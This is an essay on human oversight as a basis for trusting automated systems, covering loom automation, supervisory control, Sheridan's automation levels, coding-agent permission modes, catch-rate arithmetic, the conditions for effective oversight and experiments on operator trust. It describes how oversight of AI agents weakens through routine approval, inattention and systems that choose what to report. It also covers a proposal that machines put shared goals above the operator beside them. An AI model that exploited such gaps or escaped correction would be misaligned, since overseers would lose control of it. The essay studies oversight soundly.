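# Human oversight as the basis of trust in automated systems, from factory automation to AI

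## What does a person who supervises an automated system do?

*Automation*, a chapter in the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard, defines automation as a device or system carrying out by itself a function that a person used to carry out. Most important automated systems still have people supervising them. An airliner on autopilot has pilots on board, and an oil refinery has operators in a control room. These people provide human oversight, which means they monitor the system and correct or stop it when it goes wrong.

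The FAA standard says designers must keep the user in command and should provide a way to override the machine, except when there is too little time for a person to decide. Its reasons are that the user is ultimately responsible for the task and that automation sometimes fails. Many people would give a similar reason for being willing to fly on autopilot. On this view, which may be called the supervisor model of trust, trust in an automated system is justified because a competent person can see, check and overrule what it does. Judging this view requires knowing what that person actually does, which has changed considerably since the first machines that a worker could leave unattended.

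### A loom that stops when a thread breaks

A loom weaves a crosswise thread, the weft, through lengthwise threads called the warp. If a thread breaks on an ordinary power loom, the loom keeps running and produces damaged cloth, so someone has to watch it. The Japanese inventor Sakichi Toyoda built a device that stopped the loom as soon as the weft broke or ran out. Toyota's *The Inventions and Ideas of Sakichi Toyoda* dates the first power loom with this device to 1897. A 1905 model also stopped when a warp thread broke. According to its instruction manual, nobody had to watch the machine constantly, so one operator could run several.

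Toyoda's Type G automatic loom of 1924, which could also change shuttles without stopping, raised the number much further. One unskilled worker could supervise thirty to fifty looms at once, according to AllAboutLean's *The Toyoda Model G Loom (with Videos)*. By the end of September 1926, a single plant at Kariya was running 520 of them, according to Toyota's *Kiichiro Toyoda Invents the Automatic Loom*. At that ratio, eleven to eighteen people could have supervised them all.

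Those workers still supervised the looms, but the looms now detected thread faults themselves. The workers went to whichever loom had stopped, dealt with the thread and restarted the loom. The halting devices covered only the faults that Toyoda had designed them for, so a loom that stopped for a broken thread would keep weaving through an oil stain.

Toyota, the car maker that grew out of the loom business, made this a general principle called *jidoka*, which it translates loosely as "automation with a human touch". When something abnormal happens, either the machine detects it and stops, or a worker pulls a cord to stop the line. Toyota UK's *Jidoka* calls these mechanical and human jidoka. A display board, the *andon*, then lights up to call someone over. People need to respond only to abnormalities, so nobody has to watch a machine that is working properly. Before engineers build the detection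 into a machine, Toyota requires workers to do the job thoroughly by hand until they know what an abnormality in it looks like.

### From operator to supervisor

Stopping a loom wastes only a little cloth, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight, and a chemical plant or power station needs constant adjustment even when nothing is wrong. Once computers took over those adjustments, people in the control room no longer turned the valves themselves. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied what was left for them to do and called it supervisory control. The person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in when needed, while the system does the detailed work.

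*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a two-day workshop of nine specialists, gives the fullest early account of supervisory control. In its strict sense, the term requires that the computer "closes a control loop", which means that it repeatedly measures the result of its own action, compares it with a target and corrects the difference without human input, as a household thermostat does. The report also allows a looser sense, in which the computer condenses data for a display, or turns a short command into many detailed actions, without responding to the results itself. The two can look alike to the operator, who sees and acts on the process only through the computer.

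The term rests on an analogy with managing people. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summaries. How closely the manager has to be involved depends on how capable the staff are. The automated system can be very simple. Sheridan and Hennessy count even an elevator operator as a supervisor when he presses a button to reopen the closing doors for a late passenger. A nuclear power plant is a much more complex example. Its electronics trigger the most urgent emergency measures, such as inserting boron rods into the reactor. The operators follow up on these measures and manage less threatening failures entirely by themselves.

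Supervisors of such a plant cannot know everything that happens in it, and could not take it all in if they did. The workshop therefore described a good design as one that shows them only the information they need for a given decision, in a form they can understand, draws their attention to failures, and suggests courses of action or lays out where each would lead. But according to Bainbridge (1983), designers in practice automate what they can and leave the operator whatever they cannot work out how to automate, which may amount to "an arbitrary collection of tasks". These include checking that the automatic system is working correctly and calling for help when it is not.

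### The five tasks, in a dairy and at a keyboard

Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five tasks: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024, *Human control of AI systems*).

The first is the operator of a milk pasteurisation plant. The plant heats raw milk, holds it at a high temperature long enough to kill harmful bacteria, and cools it again, with automatic controllers running the pumps and the heater. (Psychologists have used simulated plants of this kind for many of their experiments on trust in machines.)

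The second is a programmer directing an AI agent, an AI model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex takes a request in ordinary language, looks through the project's files, plans an approach, edits files, runs commands and uses the results to continue. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers supervising agents on tasks from their own projects, then had each draw a diagram of how they did it. Sheridan's tasks were recognisable in the diagrams, though several had changed in form.

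The supervisor first plans the work. The dairy operator decides how much milk to treat in the shift and how fast. If the programmer wants a delete button on a web page, they decide what the button should do, which files the agent may change and how to tell whether the button works.

Teaching means putting the plan into a form the machine can act on. In the dairy, the operator enters set points, the target values for temperature and flow, which the controller can read in only one way. The programmer writes sentences instead. Park and colleagues found that this merged the first two tasks, planning and teaching, because the agent could act on the written plan directly. "I did planning, and the planning itself was the teaching," one backend developer told them. But sentences leave gaps, and another participant remarked that the agent fills some of them by guessing, and that the programmer discovers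 the guesses only when the work is finished.

While the plant runs, the operator monitors temperatures, flows and tank levels and occasionally adjusts a set point. The programmer can similarly monitor an agent by reading its reasoning and commands as they appear on the screen, but often leaves it alone instead. The developers described doing this for long stretches and insisted that it was different from monitoring, so the researchers made it a separate stage called Wait. Some developers used the time to instruct a second agent, and one watched YouTube.

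The dairy operator intervenes by switching a pump or the heater from automatic to manual control, or by shutting down the plant. The programmer can stop the agent and restart it with a new plan, send it a correction, or fix the code by hand, which several developers did when it was quicker than explaining.

The operator might learn that the temperature drops whenever the pump speeds up too suddenly, and plan the next shift accordingly. Programmers learn too, but many also write the lesson in a file in the project folder, which the agent will use in later tasks. That file now holds some of the knowledge that Sheridan described as being in the supervisor's memory.

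The tasks repeat at different speeds. While monitoring, the supervisor makes small adjustments very often. They intervene and go back to teaching the system less often, and use what they have learned to make a new plan least often.

Sheridan's monitoring included judging whether the result was satisfactory, but the developers treated that as a different activity, so Park and colleagues separated it from monitoring and named it Review. It includes reading the changed code, running tests, and clicking the new button to see what happens. The dairy operator who watches the thermometer is monitoring a process, and can divert the milk before it reaches a carton. A laboratory technician who tests a sample from the finished batch can examine the whole result and take time over it, but the test can't affect anything that has already shipped. Similarly, a code review may well catch a bug that nobody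 could have spotted as the commands scrolled past, but it comes too late if one of those commands deleted the customer database.

Developers seem to write more about review than about monitoring. Park and colleagues tagged 1,114 remarks about supervision in 30 Reddit threads, and found that 366 concerned review and 73 concerned monitoring. The threads were chosen because they contained many such remarks, and the counts show only what people write about, so they are weak evidence of how anyone spends the working day.

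### What each level of automation takes from the person

How much of this work is left to the person depends on how much the machine does without being asked. The best-known scale of this has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person gives up at this step |
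|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a job that the person has worked out in full | The carrying out |
| 2 | Helps to work out the options | Part of the search for options |
| 3 | Suggests one option, which the person need not follow | The first pick among the options |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not take | The selecting; the person still decides whether to act |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Starting the action; a yes is enough |
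| 6 | Selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | The yes; the action goes ahead unless the person objects |
| 7 | Does the whole job and tells the person what it did | The chance to object beforehand |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked | The automatic report |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides what to report | The say over what gets reported |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job, and whether to report it | The decision to do the job at all |

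Up to level 7, the person gives up work and decisions. From level 8, the person mostly loses information, and a supervisor at level 8 has to suspect something before asking about it. The computer selects and performs the same action at levels 5 and 6, but if the supervisor is away, nothing happens until they return at level 5, while the action goes ahead at level 6.

Discussions of AI often mark this distinction with two phrases. A human *in the loop* approves each action, as at level 5, while a human *on the loop* watches and may interrupt, as at level 6. The dairy operator is on the loop, since nobody approves every small correction to a heater. At level 7 and above, the person is neither in nor on the loop and can only check afterwards.

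Tsamados and colleagues point out that the scale came without proper guidance on applying it in different settings, and they cite other researchers who say it lacks empirical validation. A single number also fits badly when a system may do some things unasked and others only with approval, as is normal with coding agents. Still, people keep producing such scales. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for keeping evidence of what coding agents do, has five levels. At the lowest, the agent only suggests code and the person applies every change. In the middle, the agent edits files without step-by-step approval, and the person reviews only the agent's claims that remain unverified or contested. At the top, the agent merges and deploys software within a policy, while the person writes the policy and reads the audit. Unlike in earlier scales, an agent has to earn its level separately for each class of task,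 and it drops back automatically if its measured performance gets worse.

### Permission prompts

In a coding agent, the choice between these positions is a setting. A permission prompt is an AI agent's request for a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. For instance, the agent shows the command it is about to run and waits for a yes or no.

*Choose a permission mode*, in the Claude Code Docs, describes the levels of supervision available for Anthropic's agent. In Manual mode, the programmer must approve most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, though Claude Code can read files in the project folder without asking. In a second mode, it can also edit files without asking but still needs approval for most commands. In the least restrictive mode, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated machines, it runs nearly everything without approval. The exceptions,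 by default, are a few actions such as recognised commands to delete critical folders.

Auto mode lies between these. In this mode a second AI model, a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in the programmer's place. Anthropic recommends it for long tasks and for "reducing prompt fatigue". A programmer who is present can still watch and interrupt, and so is on the loop. As of December 2026, current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode by default in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, so a programmer who wants to approve each edit and command now has to choose a different mode.

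### Trust and reliance

A person who leaves auto mode on may or may not trust the agent. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system whose failure could harm them, and it is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Reliance is leaving a task to the system, whether or not the person trusts it. Trust and reliance usually go together and are easy to confuse, so researchers have to measure them separately. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* is a thesis based on experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control, and the experiments separately recorded which parts of the plant they then ran automatically and which by hand.

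How much a person relies on an automated system can differ from how much they trust it. A dairy operator who thinks poorly of the heater's controller may leave it on all afternoon because a pump needs attention. Another operator may think highly of the controller but still run the heater by hand on a quiet day to stay in practice. A programmer with an hour to a deadline may switch off every approval prompt for an agent that she would not call trustworthy.

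## Why should being able to check a system make it reasonable to trust it?

A programmer who switches off the approval prompts gives up what, on the supervisor model, made it reasonable to depend on the agent. While the prompts were on, she could refuse a bad command before it ran. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The system makes some errors, and some of them could harm people.
2. A supervisor can notice most of those errors in time.
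3. Having noticed an error, the supervisor can stop it or undo it before it does harm.
4. The supervisor actually does both of these things.
5. It is reasonable to depend on an arrangement that lets few harmful errors through.
6. So it is reasonable to depend on the system while the supervisor is supervising it.

People usually leave the fourth premise unstated because they tend to describe supervisors by what they can do. A pilot who can disconnect the autopilot may not notice in time that she should. "Few" in the fifth premise has no fixed value. A handful of crashes is too many for an airline, even though a firm can tolerate that many late invoice payments.

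The conclusion holds only while someone is supervising, but checking can also justify trust when nobody is. A supervisor who has examined a lot of the system's work and found few errors has evidence that it makes few, and so has a reason to rely on the next piece of work even if nobody looks at it. Checking therefore stops errors before they do harm and also provides evidence of how reliable the system is, and one can happen without the other. For example, a laboratory technician who tests milk from a batch that has already shipped doesn't keep bad milk from leaving the plant, but still learns something about how reliable the plant is.

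### How many errors get past the checker

Suppose that a firm's software reads 10,000 invoices and enters the amounts in the accounts, and that a clerk compares the entries with the invoices. Call the error rate p, the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. Call the catch rate d, the share of those errors that the checker notices and stops. The share of all outputs that are wrong and get through anyway is then

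p(1 − d)

If p is 2%, the software gets 200 amounts wrong. A clerk with a catch rate of 90% lets 20 of them through. With a catch rate of 10%, 180 get through, which is not much better than having no clerk. A clerk who approves everything has a catch rate of zero, however many entries they review. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that any approval step people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all".

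The formula shows why supervision is attractive when nobody knows how to build a better machine. The good clerk cuts the errors in the accounts to a tenth without any change to the software. To get the same result with the poor clerk, the firm would need software that makes only a ninth as many errors.

Unfortunately, d may depend on p. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that people are especially likely to accept a machine's output uncritically when the machine works well, since it is then rational for them to attend to something else. Suppose the software improves until p is only 1%, and the good clerk relaxes until d is 70%. Now 30 wrong amounts get through instead of 20, even though the software is better. These figures are invented, and only experiments can show how far real catch rates fall.

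The formula also leaves out the mistakes that the clerk adds. Sterz and colleagues note that people sometimes override outputs that were right, because they trust the system too little or themselves too much. If the clerk wrongly changes a share f of the right entries, the total share of errors becomes p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f. If f is 1%, the clerk spoils 98 of the 9,800 right entries. The good clerk then leaves 118 errors, still fewer than the 200 the software alone would leave, but the poor clerk leaves 278. A checker reduces the number of errors only if pd is greater than (1 − p)f, and this gets harder to satisfy as the machine improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil. Counting errors this way also treats them all as equally bad, so a clerk who finds 90% of them counts as good even after missing a payment with three extra zeros.

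The evidence that checking yields has a similar weakness. What the firm can easily count is corrections, and the share of outputs that the clerk corrects (leaving the spoiled ones aside) is pd. Suppose a manager sees 20 corrections at the end of the month. Perhaps the software made 200 errors and a poor clerk caught a tenth of them, which leaves 180 in the accounts. Or perhaps it made about 22 and a good clerk caught nine in ten, which leaves two. The number of corrections is the same in both cases. It tells the manager how good the software is only if the manager already knows how good the clerk is, which the firm could find out by planting some wrong amounts and counting how many the clerk finds. (Even if the clerk never missed an error, a clean sample would support only a limited claim about the invoices outside it.)

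### What the supervisor needs

Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers, concluded that a person's oversight reduces risk if and only if the person has power to change the outcome (causal power), access to the relevant knowledge (epistemic access), control over their own actions and attention (self-control), and intentions that fit the role (fitting intentions). A shortage of any one of these can make the oversight ineffective, which may explain why one person's catch rate is 90% and another's is 10%.

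A factory worker has no power to stop a machine with a button that has come loose from its wiring. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a pseudo-option because it only seems to let the person influence the machine. The eight tutors whom Faas and colleagues followed for three months had a milder version of this problem. They worked on a university statistics course where 159 students could discuss exercises with an AI learning assistant. Each tutor read at least five conversations a week, with the names removed, and wrote feedback on how the assistant had behaved. The lecturer sensibly wanted to check how good the feedback was before letting it affect what students saw, so it went into the assistant only once. As a result, a tutor who spotted a bad explanation in an ordinary week could do little about the next one. The tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered even after the researchers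 had redesigned the screens they used.

A doctor who has rarely seen a disease may have full authority to reject a diagnostic system's answer, yet accept a wrong one because they lack the knowledge a specialist would have used to catch the error. Sterz and colleagues require the person overseeing a system to know enough to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it, but not to have perfect knowledge. The knowledge needed can include social norms as well as technical facts.

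Their example for self-control is a person who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander. The overseer understands the vehicles and has a working stop control, but isn't paying attention when one goes wrong. Severe lack of sleep would have the same effect.

The overseer of a university admissions system may have power, knowledge and attention but use them to overrule the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. The fault here is in the overseer's intentions, which can also go wrong without malice. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report each time they override a system may let a doubtful output stand because they feel unable to justify changing it.

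The supervisor model describes a competent person who "can see, check and overrule" what the system does. This covers power and knowledge but not attention or intentions, so somebody who has drifted off at the controls would still fit the description. Calling the person competent doesn't add either one. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because it roughly means knowing what to do and being able to do it, which their conditions already include. The fourth premise of the argument needs both attention and the right intentions, and these depend partly on the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the four conditions to the design of work: stimulating tasks and some autonomy help people stay attentive, and satisfying work makes the right intentions more likely, though no design will keep out everyone with bad ones. One of the tutors'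 most prominent complaints was that their task was repetitive.

Sterz and colleagues add that the first three conditions are also what it takes to be morally responsible for an outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. If an organisation puts someone in charge of a system without giving them power over it, that person therefore can neither prevent the harm nor fairly be blamed for it. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave it to the context how much power or knowledge is enough. This makes the four conditions more useful for finding out why oversight fails than for certifying that it works.

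### Does trust begin where checking ends?

Many philosophers would have a more basic objection to the supervisor model. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann (2000), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, gives the example of hiring a babysitter and leaving him or her unsupervised in your apartment. It would be odd to say that parents who spent the evening listening at the door trusted the babysitter. The philosopher Annette Baier wrote in 2013 that trust involves "economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits" (quoted in Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2023, *How much do you trust me?*). The economist Partha Dasgupta placed trust "before one can monitor the actions of … others". If they are right, the supervisor model bases trust on checking, which is what people do instead of trusting. For example, a programmer who reads every command before approving it seems to be trusting her own reading rather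 than the system.

Monitoring can reduce trust without ruling it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* says that past a certain threshold, perhaps, the more someone monitors and constrains a person, the less they trust that person. Loi and colleagues turned this into a measure that applies to machines as well as people. When someone relies on another to reach a goal, the strength of their trust depends on how good a result they expect and how much effort they intend to put into monitoring, such as three hours a week supervising a doctoral student. More planned monitoring means less trust. On this measure, a programmer who approves every command trusts a coding agent less than one who expects the same result and only glances at the finished code.

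Part of the disagreement is about what "trust" means. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, collected the definitions that researchers use most. One, from Mayer and colleagues in 1995, makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control" that party. On that definition, being able to check can't be the reason for trust, because trust is whatever willingness would remain without the check. Another, which Lee and See proposed for automation in 2004, has no such clause and describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A check can be a reason for that attitude as long as some vulnerability remains, and some nearly always does. Even with the good clerk, 20 wrong amounts end up in the accounts. Baier's earlier work,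 from 1986, put the acceptance of vulnerability at the centre of trust, and Loi and colleagues observe that a lack of monitoring is only one source of vulnerability.

The sociologist Diego Gambetta, who edited the collection with Luhmann's chapter, is closer to the supervisor model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts him among those who think the central problem is how likely the other party is to be motivated to do what is needed. On such "risk-assessment views", we trust people whenever we judge the risk of relying on them to be low, so a record of past checks could justify trust by giving us good reason to judge the risk low. Critics reply that these views cannot tell trust from mere reliance. A broken alarm clock only disappoints the owner who relied on it, whereas a person can betray someone who trusted them. Baier distinguishes trust from reliance by this possibility of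 betrayal, so on her view nobody can trust an autopilot in the full sense, with or without a supervisor. That is a good reason to use the word "trust" carefully, but we still need to know when it is reasonable to depend on a machine, and the supervisor model is an answer to that question.

### The supervisor whom the passenger never meets

A more substantial reply is that the person who trusts a system need not be the person who checks it. During a flight, an airline passenger monitors neither the autopilot nor the pilots who oversee it. By Baier's standard, she fully trusts the whole arrangement of autopilot, pilots and airline. The pilots' checking is part of that arrangement, as brakes are part of a car, so it can be a reason for her trust without replacing it.

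Luhmann might have said that she has confidence rather than trust. He reserves "trust" for cases in which people take a risk they know they could avoid, and would regret the choice if it went badly. People who never consider an alternative have only confidence, and if things go wrong they blame something outside themselves. He allows that many cases can be seen either way. A patient's decision to see a doctor, for example, can be seen as a risky choice or as a sign of unavoidable confidence in the medical system.

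Trusting the whole arrangement avoids the objection, but it makes the trust harder to justify. For example, a patient's hospital might use software to read scans and have a radiologist sign off on each result. The patient needs all four of the conditions in Sterz and colleagues' account to hold for a radiologist she has never met, and she cannot see whether this person had ten minutes for her scan or ten seconds. She benefits directly if the radiologist stops an error in her scan. The radiologist can also learn how good the software is by comparing thousands of scans with its readings, but the patient learns nothing from those comparisons unless the hospital publishes them. Her evidence is indirect, since it consists of the radiologist's licence, which could be lost, and the hospital's reputation. She can be told that a doctor reviews every result and still not know whether those reviews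 catch 90% of the software's errors or 10%.

Besides catching errors, a human supervisor gives passengers and patients someone to hold responsible. A passenger can only be disappointed in an autopilot that fails, but she can blame a pilot who was watching a film when it happened. Some people may want a person in charge for this reason, however many errors that person catches. The reason makes sense only if the person could have done something about the failure. Faas and colleagues warn that overseers who lack the conditions for effective oversight can end up responsible for outcomes they could not effectively influence.

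### Checking now in order to check less later

Another reply to the philosophers is that checking can come before trust and help produce it. A hospital may have a senior surgeon stand beside a new surgeon for the first operations, then look in from time to time, then stop checking. The early supervision does not damage the later trust. Loi and colleagues accept that monitoring can change both how likely the other party is to succeed and how confident the monitor is of success, although their model sets aside changes in confidence for simplicity. McGrath and colleagues report that in human teams, trust then limits the need for time-consuming control. A coding agent that has to earn its autonomy under the *Soei* scheme would go through much the same process as the new surgeon.

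This reply relies only on the second thing that checking does, which is to provide evidence about p. As the checks thin out, people catch fewer errors. If the catch rate falls from 90% to 10% while the software still gets 2% of invoices wrong, nine times as many errors reach the accounts. The early checks therefore have to show that the system's error rate would be tolerable with hardly anyone watching, not just that the system did well under supervision. The evidence also goes out of date. A surgeon is the same person from one month to the next, but a software company can replace the model behind a product overnight, and the old version's record may be little guide to how the new one performs. Some checking has to continue for anyone to notice a difference.

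### Is the picture too one-sided?

In all of these arguments, the person watches and corrects, and the machine is either right or wrong. Erin Chiou and John D. Lee, in *Trusting Automation* (2023), think this picture fits capable automation badly. They reviewed the research and found that much of it aimed to calibrate people's trust. They propose that it should aim instead "to support a process of trusting through automation responsivity". They argue that as automation becomes more capable and organisations less hierarchical, operators become co-operators of the machine, and researchers should study how people can influence it as well as how it influences them. A system's responsiveness and its ability to resolve conflicting goals may then matter more for design than its reliability.

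Chiou developed the idea further with another colleague, Jessica R. Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, which defines responsivity as the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations, given the goals at hand. They write that research on supervisory control has mostly measured how well operators detect signals, and has tried to improve detection by adjusting the workload or the information on display. But more information can also overwhelm people and tire them of making decisions, until they hand the machine both the work and their sense of responsibility for it. A responsive system would alert its user when a case comes up that it can't handle, instead of only stating its limits in the terms of use. It would also time its messages well, since a fast answer can be a harmful interruption.

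Chiou and Jessica Lee sort responsivity into five working criteria. The machine should have the resources for its task and report promptly when it lacks them. It should anticipate the person's needs and act when the person has missed a signal. It should be clear which of them is doing what. The machine should also keep track of changes in its surroundings, and it should put shared goals first. Chiou and Lee derived these criteria from 15 issues their team had listed, then searched the literature for support. The search found 2,981 titles, 315 of them highly relevant, and they report substantial support for each criterion. They had not yet tried the resulting measure on people, so the claim that responsivity matters as much as reliability remains a proposal.

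Much of it would fit inside the supervisor model. A machine that draws attention to a signal the operator has missed is raising d. The two accounts differ when people have not agreed on what counts as an error. Each invoice has a correct amount, so p and d have definite values. But a team planning an evacuation has to weigh speed against safety, and two competent planners may disagree about which of two plans is the mistake. A catch rate means little until they have settled what they want, and a system that helps them settle it may be more useful than one that reliably produces the same plan. Reliability still comes first for reading invoices or holding an altitude. In those tasks, responsiveness without reliability could be dangerous, because people might trust a system that is attentive and pleasant to work with more than its results justify.

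The criterion about shared goals differs most from the supervisor model. Chiou and Jessica Lee want the machine to prioritize the shared goals, such as those of a military commander, even when they conflict with the goals of the person working beside it. That person could still watch the machine and object, but could no longer count on overruling it. The third premise of the argument would then be false of the operator. For the argument to hold, the premise would have to be true of the commander, who may be far away and may not be watching the machine.

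## How do supervisors come to trust the machines they supervise?

A supervisor who checks a machine's work gathers evidence of its reliability, but her trust may not match that evidence. Her colleagues' opinions may have influenced her before she first used the machine, or she may still distrust it because it worked badly one afternoon a year earlier. She may also leave it running because she doubts she could do the job better by hand. By the 1980s, psychologists were studying how operators come to trust machines, often through experiments with simulated dairies.

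### Faith in a pump

Bonnie Muir, who ran some of the earliest of these experiments, took her theory from research on close relationships. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna had proposed in 1985 that people first trust a partner because the partner behaves predictably. Later they see the partner as a dependable person, and finally they have faith that the partner will be caring in situations the couple has never faced.

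*A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) describes how Muir applied a model of trust between couples to machines. A pump is predictable if it acts consistently in a given situation. It is dependable if the operator can count on the pump as a whole, not just on particular things it has done. Faith is the operator's expectation that the pump will also cope with conditions in which nobody has seen it work. Muir expected operators to go through the same stages as couples, with faith coming last.

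*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996) reports two experiments by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray on operators' trust in an automated system. The operators had to pasteurise as much milk as they could, and they could either set the pump that fed the heater by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. The experiment that later researchers repeated had only six operators, all male engineering students, who first trained for at least seven sessions.

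Muir and Moray then varied the pump's reliability. It delivered exactly the flow requested, missed it by a constant proportion, or missed it by an amount that varied at random. The display of the flow was also correct, wrong by a constant proportion, or randomly wrong, which gave nine versions of the plant. The operators repeatedly rated how much they trusted the pump, along with its competence, predictability and other qualities.

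Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even an error that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. An operator who distrusted one function of a component tended to distrust its other function too, but not a separate component in the same plant. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the work by hand when they distrusted it.

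The stages, however, appeared in reverse order. At first, the operators' ratings of faith best predicted their overall trust. Dependability later became the best predictor, followed by predictability. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, offers an explanation. The operators had read a description of what the automation was for, which gave them a reason for faith in it before they had seen enough of its behaviour to call it predictable.

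Muir and Moray also found that operators monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. That is sensible if the trust is deserved, since attention is limited. But on the supervisor model, trust is justified because somebody is checking, and here trust seems to reduce the checking. (Later experiments on complacency measured how many failures people then miss.)

### Trust set against self-confidence

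An operator choosing between automatic and manual control has to judge her own ability as well as the machine's. John D. Lee, who later wrote the 2004 review with See and the critique of the field with Chiou, studied this choice for his doctorate under Moray. His 1992 thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, contains four experiments, and he and Moray published papers from the work in 1992 and 1994.

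Faults in the plant lowered operators' trust, and even a passing fault affected it over several trials. If the fault persisted, trust partly recovered. If operators had judged the controller purely on statistics, their trust would not have recovered, because a continuing fault gave them no new reason to trust it. Perhaps they had learned to work around the fault and were rating how well they could manage with the controller.

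In the next experiment, Lee compared the operators' trust with their confidence in their own manual control. Call the first T and the second C, both rated on the same scale. Roughly speaking, an operator tends to use the automatic controller when T − C is positive and to work by hand when it is negative. Someone with a T of 40 and a C of 20 relies on a controller she thinks poorly of. Someone with a T of 80 and a C of 95 turns off a controller she thinks highly of. (I.e. a low opinion of oneself can have the same effect as a high opinion of the machine.)

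Operators also differed in how readily they used automation, and these biases matched their general attitudes to it. Lee built a statistical model that followed operators from trial to trial, using their trust, self-confidence and individual bias. It accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much they used the plant's three automatic controllers. In a further experiment with different faults, the model still described operators' choices.

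A supervisor can rely on a machine too much without overrating it. A programmer working in a language she hardly knows may accept an agent's code because she has little confidence in her own. Her inexperience also makes it hard for her to notice the agent's mistakes.

### What survived replication

Researchers cited the sequence of faith, dependability and predictability for more than two decades before anyone tested it directly. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the original procedure and found that dependability predicted trust best throughout. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, ran two more experiments, one with engineering students like the six in the original study. Dependability again came first, and predictability and faith became important later. The two teams overlapped, so their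 results are not independent, but neither team found the order Muir predicted or the reverse order she and Moray reported.

In her thesis, Jieun Lee, first author on the 2021 paper, describes in detail two replications at the University of Tsukuba in Japan.

| | Muir and Moray | Lee, first replication | Lee, second replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 6 male engineering students | 12 male students | 12 engineering students, 6 of them women |
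| Errors that lowered overall trust | Pump and display | Display only | Display only |
| Best predictor of overall trust | Faith, then dependability, then predictability | Dependability throughout | Dependability, except for faith at the end of training |
| Time with the pump on automatic | 12% | 64% | 27% |
| Correlation of trust with automatic use | High | 0.31 | 0.09, not statistically significant |

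None of these experiments is large enough to settle the order. Lee had to exclude three operators from the first replication and two from the second because they crashed the plant. With the nine who remained in the first, she was trying to separate three ratings that tended to rise and fall together. The questions also overlap. The dependability question asked how far the operator could count on the pump to do its job, and the overall trust question asked how far the operator trusted the pump. People will probably answer such similar questions similarly, so it is not surprising that dependability did well.

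The finding about competence largely holds if it is reworded to say that operators trusted a pump they thought was working. In Lee's replications, "responsibility" usually predicted trust better than competence did, but her questionnaire defined the two similarly. Responsibility meant performing the task the pump was designed for and maintaining the volume of milk in the system, and competence meant performing its function properly and producing the requested flow.

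Operators' trust depended heavily on the display. In the first replication, average trust was 83 out of 100 with a correct display and 75 with a randomly wrong one, while errors in the pump itself made no significant difference. Most operators noticed that something was wrong, but they could not say whether it was the pump or the display. This fits Muir and Moray's claim that trust follows perceived competence, and it means that an error nobody perceives may not reduce trust in a machine at all. The second replication also supports their claim that distrust spreads within a component, because display errors lowered trust in the pump's control and one kind of control error lowered trust in its display.

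The link between trust and use is less secure, since it was moderate in one replication and close to zero in the other. Self-confidence may be part of the reason. Many of the Tsukuba students found the plant hard to run by hand, and Lee suspects that this pushed them towards the automatic pump whether or not they trusted it. In her second replication, operators whose trust exceeded their self-confidence averaged 19 manual adjustments to the pump per run, compared with 45 for those with more self-confidence than trust. The first group spent 31% of the time on automatic and the second 25%, a much smaller difference.

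Neither replication measured monitoring. But John Lee's last experiment, with different operators, also found that people looked more often at automation they distrusted, so that result does not depend on Muir and Moray alone.

### What trust rests on, and how to judge it

Lee and See suggest that Muir's three qualities, which they call performance, process and purpose, are kinds of evidence and need not come in any order. For the automatic controller of a dairy's heater, performance is what the controller does, such as holding the temperature steady for a month. Process is how it works. An operator who knows that it measures the milk as it leaves the heater can work out that it will respond late to a sudden change in flow. Purpose is what the designers built it for. If they built it for milk, an operator who has switched to cream has less reason to trust it, even after a perfect month.

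People use evidence about one aspect of a machine to judge other aspects. A long record of good performance suggests that the process is sound, and a new operator who knows a controller's purpose can guess how it will perform. Lee and See argue that trust is stable when it rests on several kinds of evidence and can be fragile when it rests on one. Computerised control rooms may remove some of that evidence. "I used to listen to sounds the boiler makes," one operator told Shoshana Zuboff, who studied workplaces as they adopted computers. He had also judged the fire by its colour, and was uncomfortable being moved away from it.

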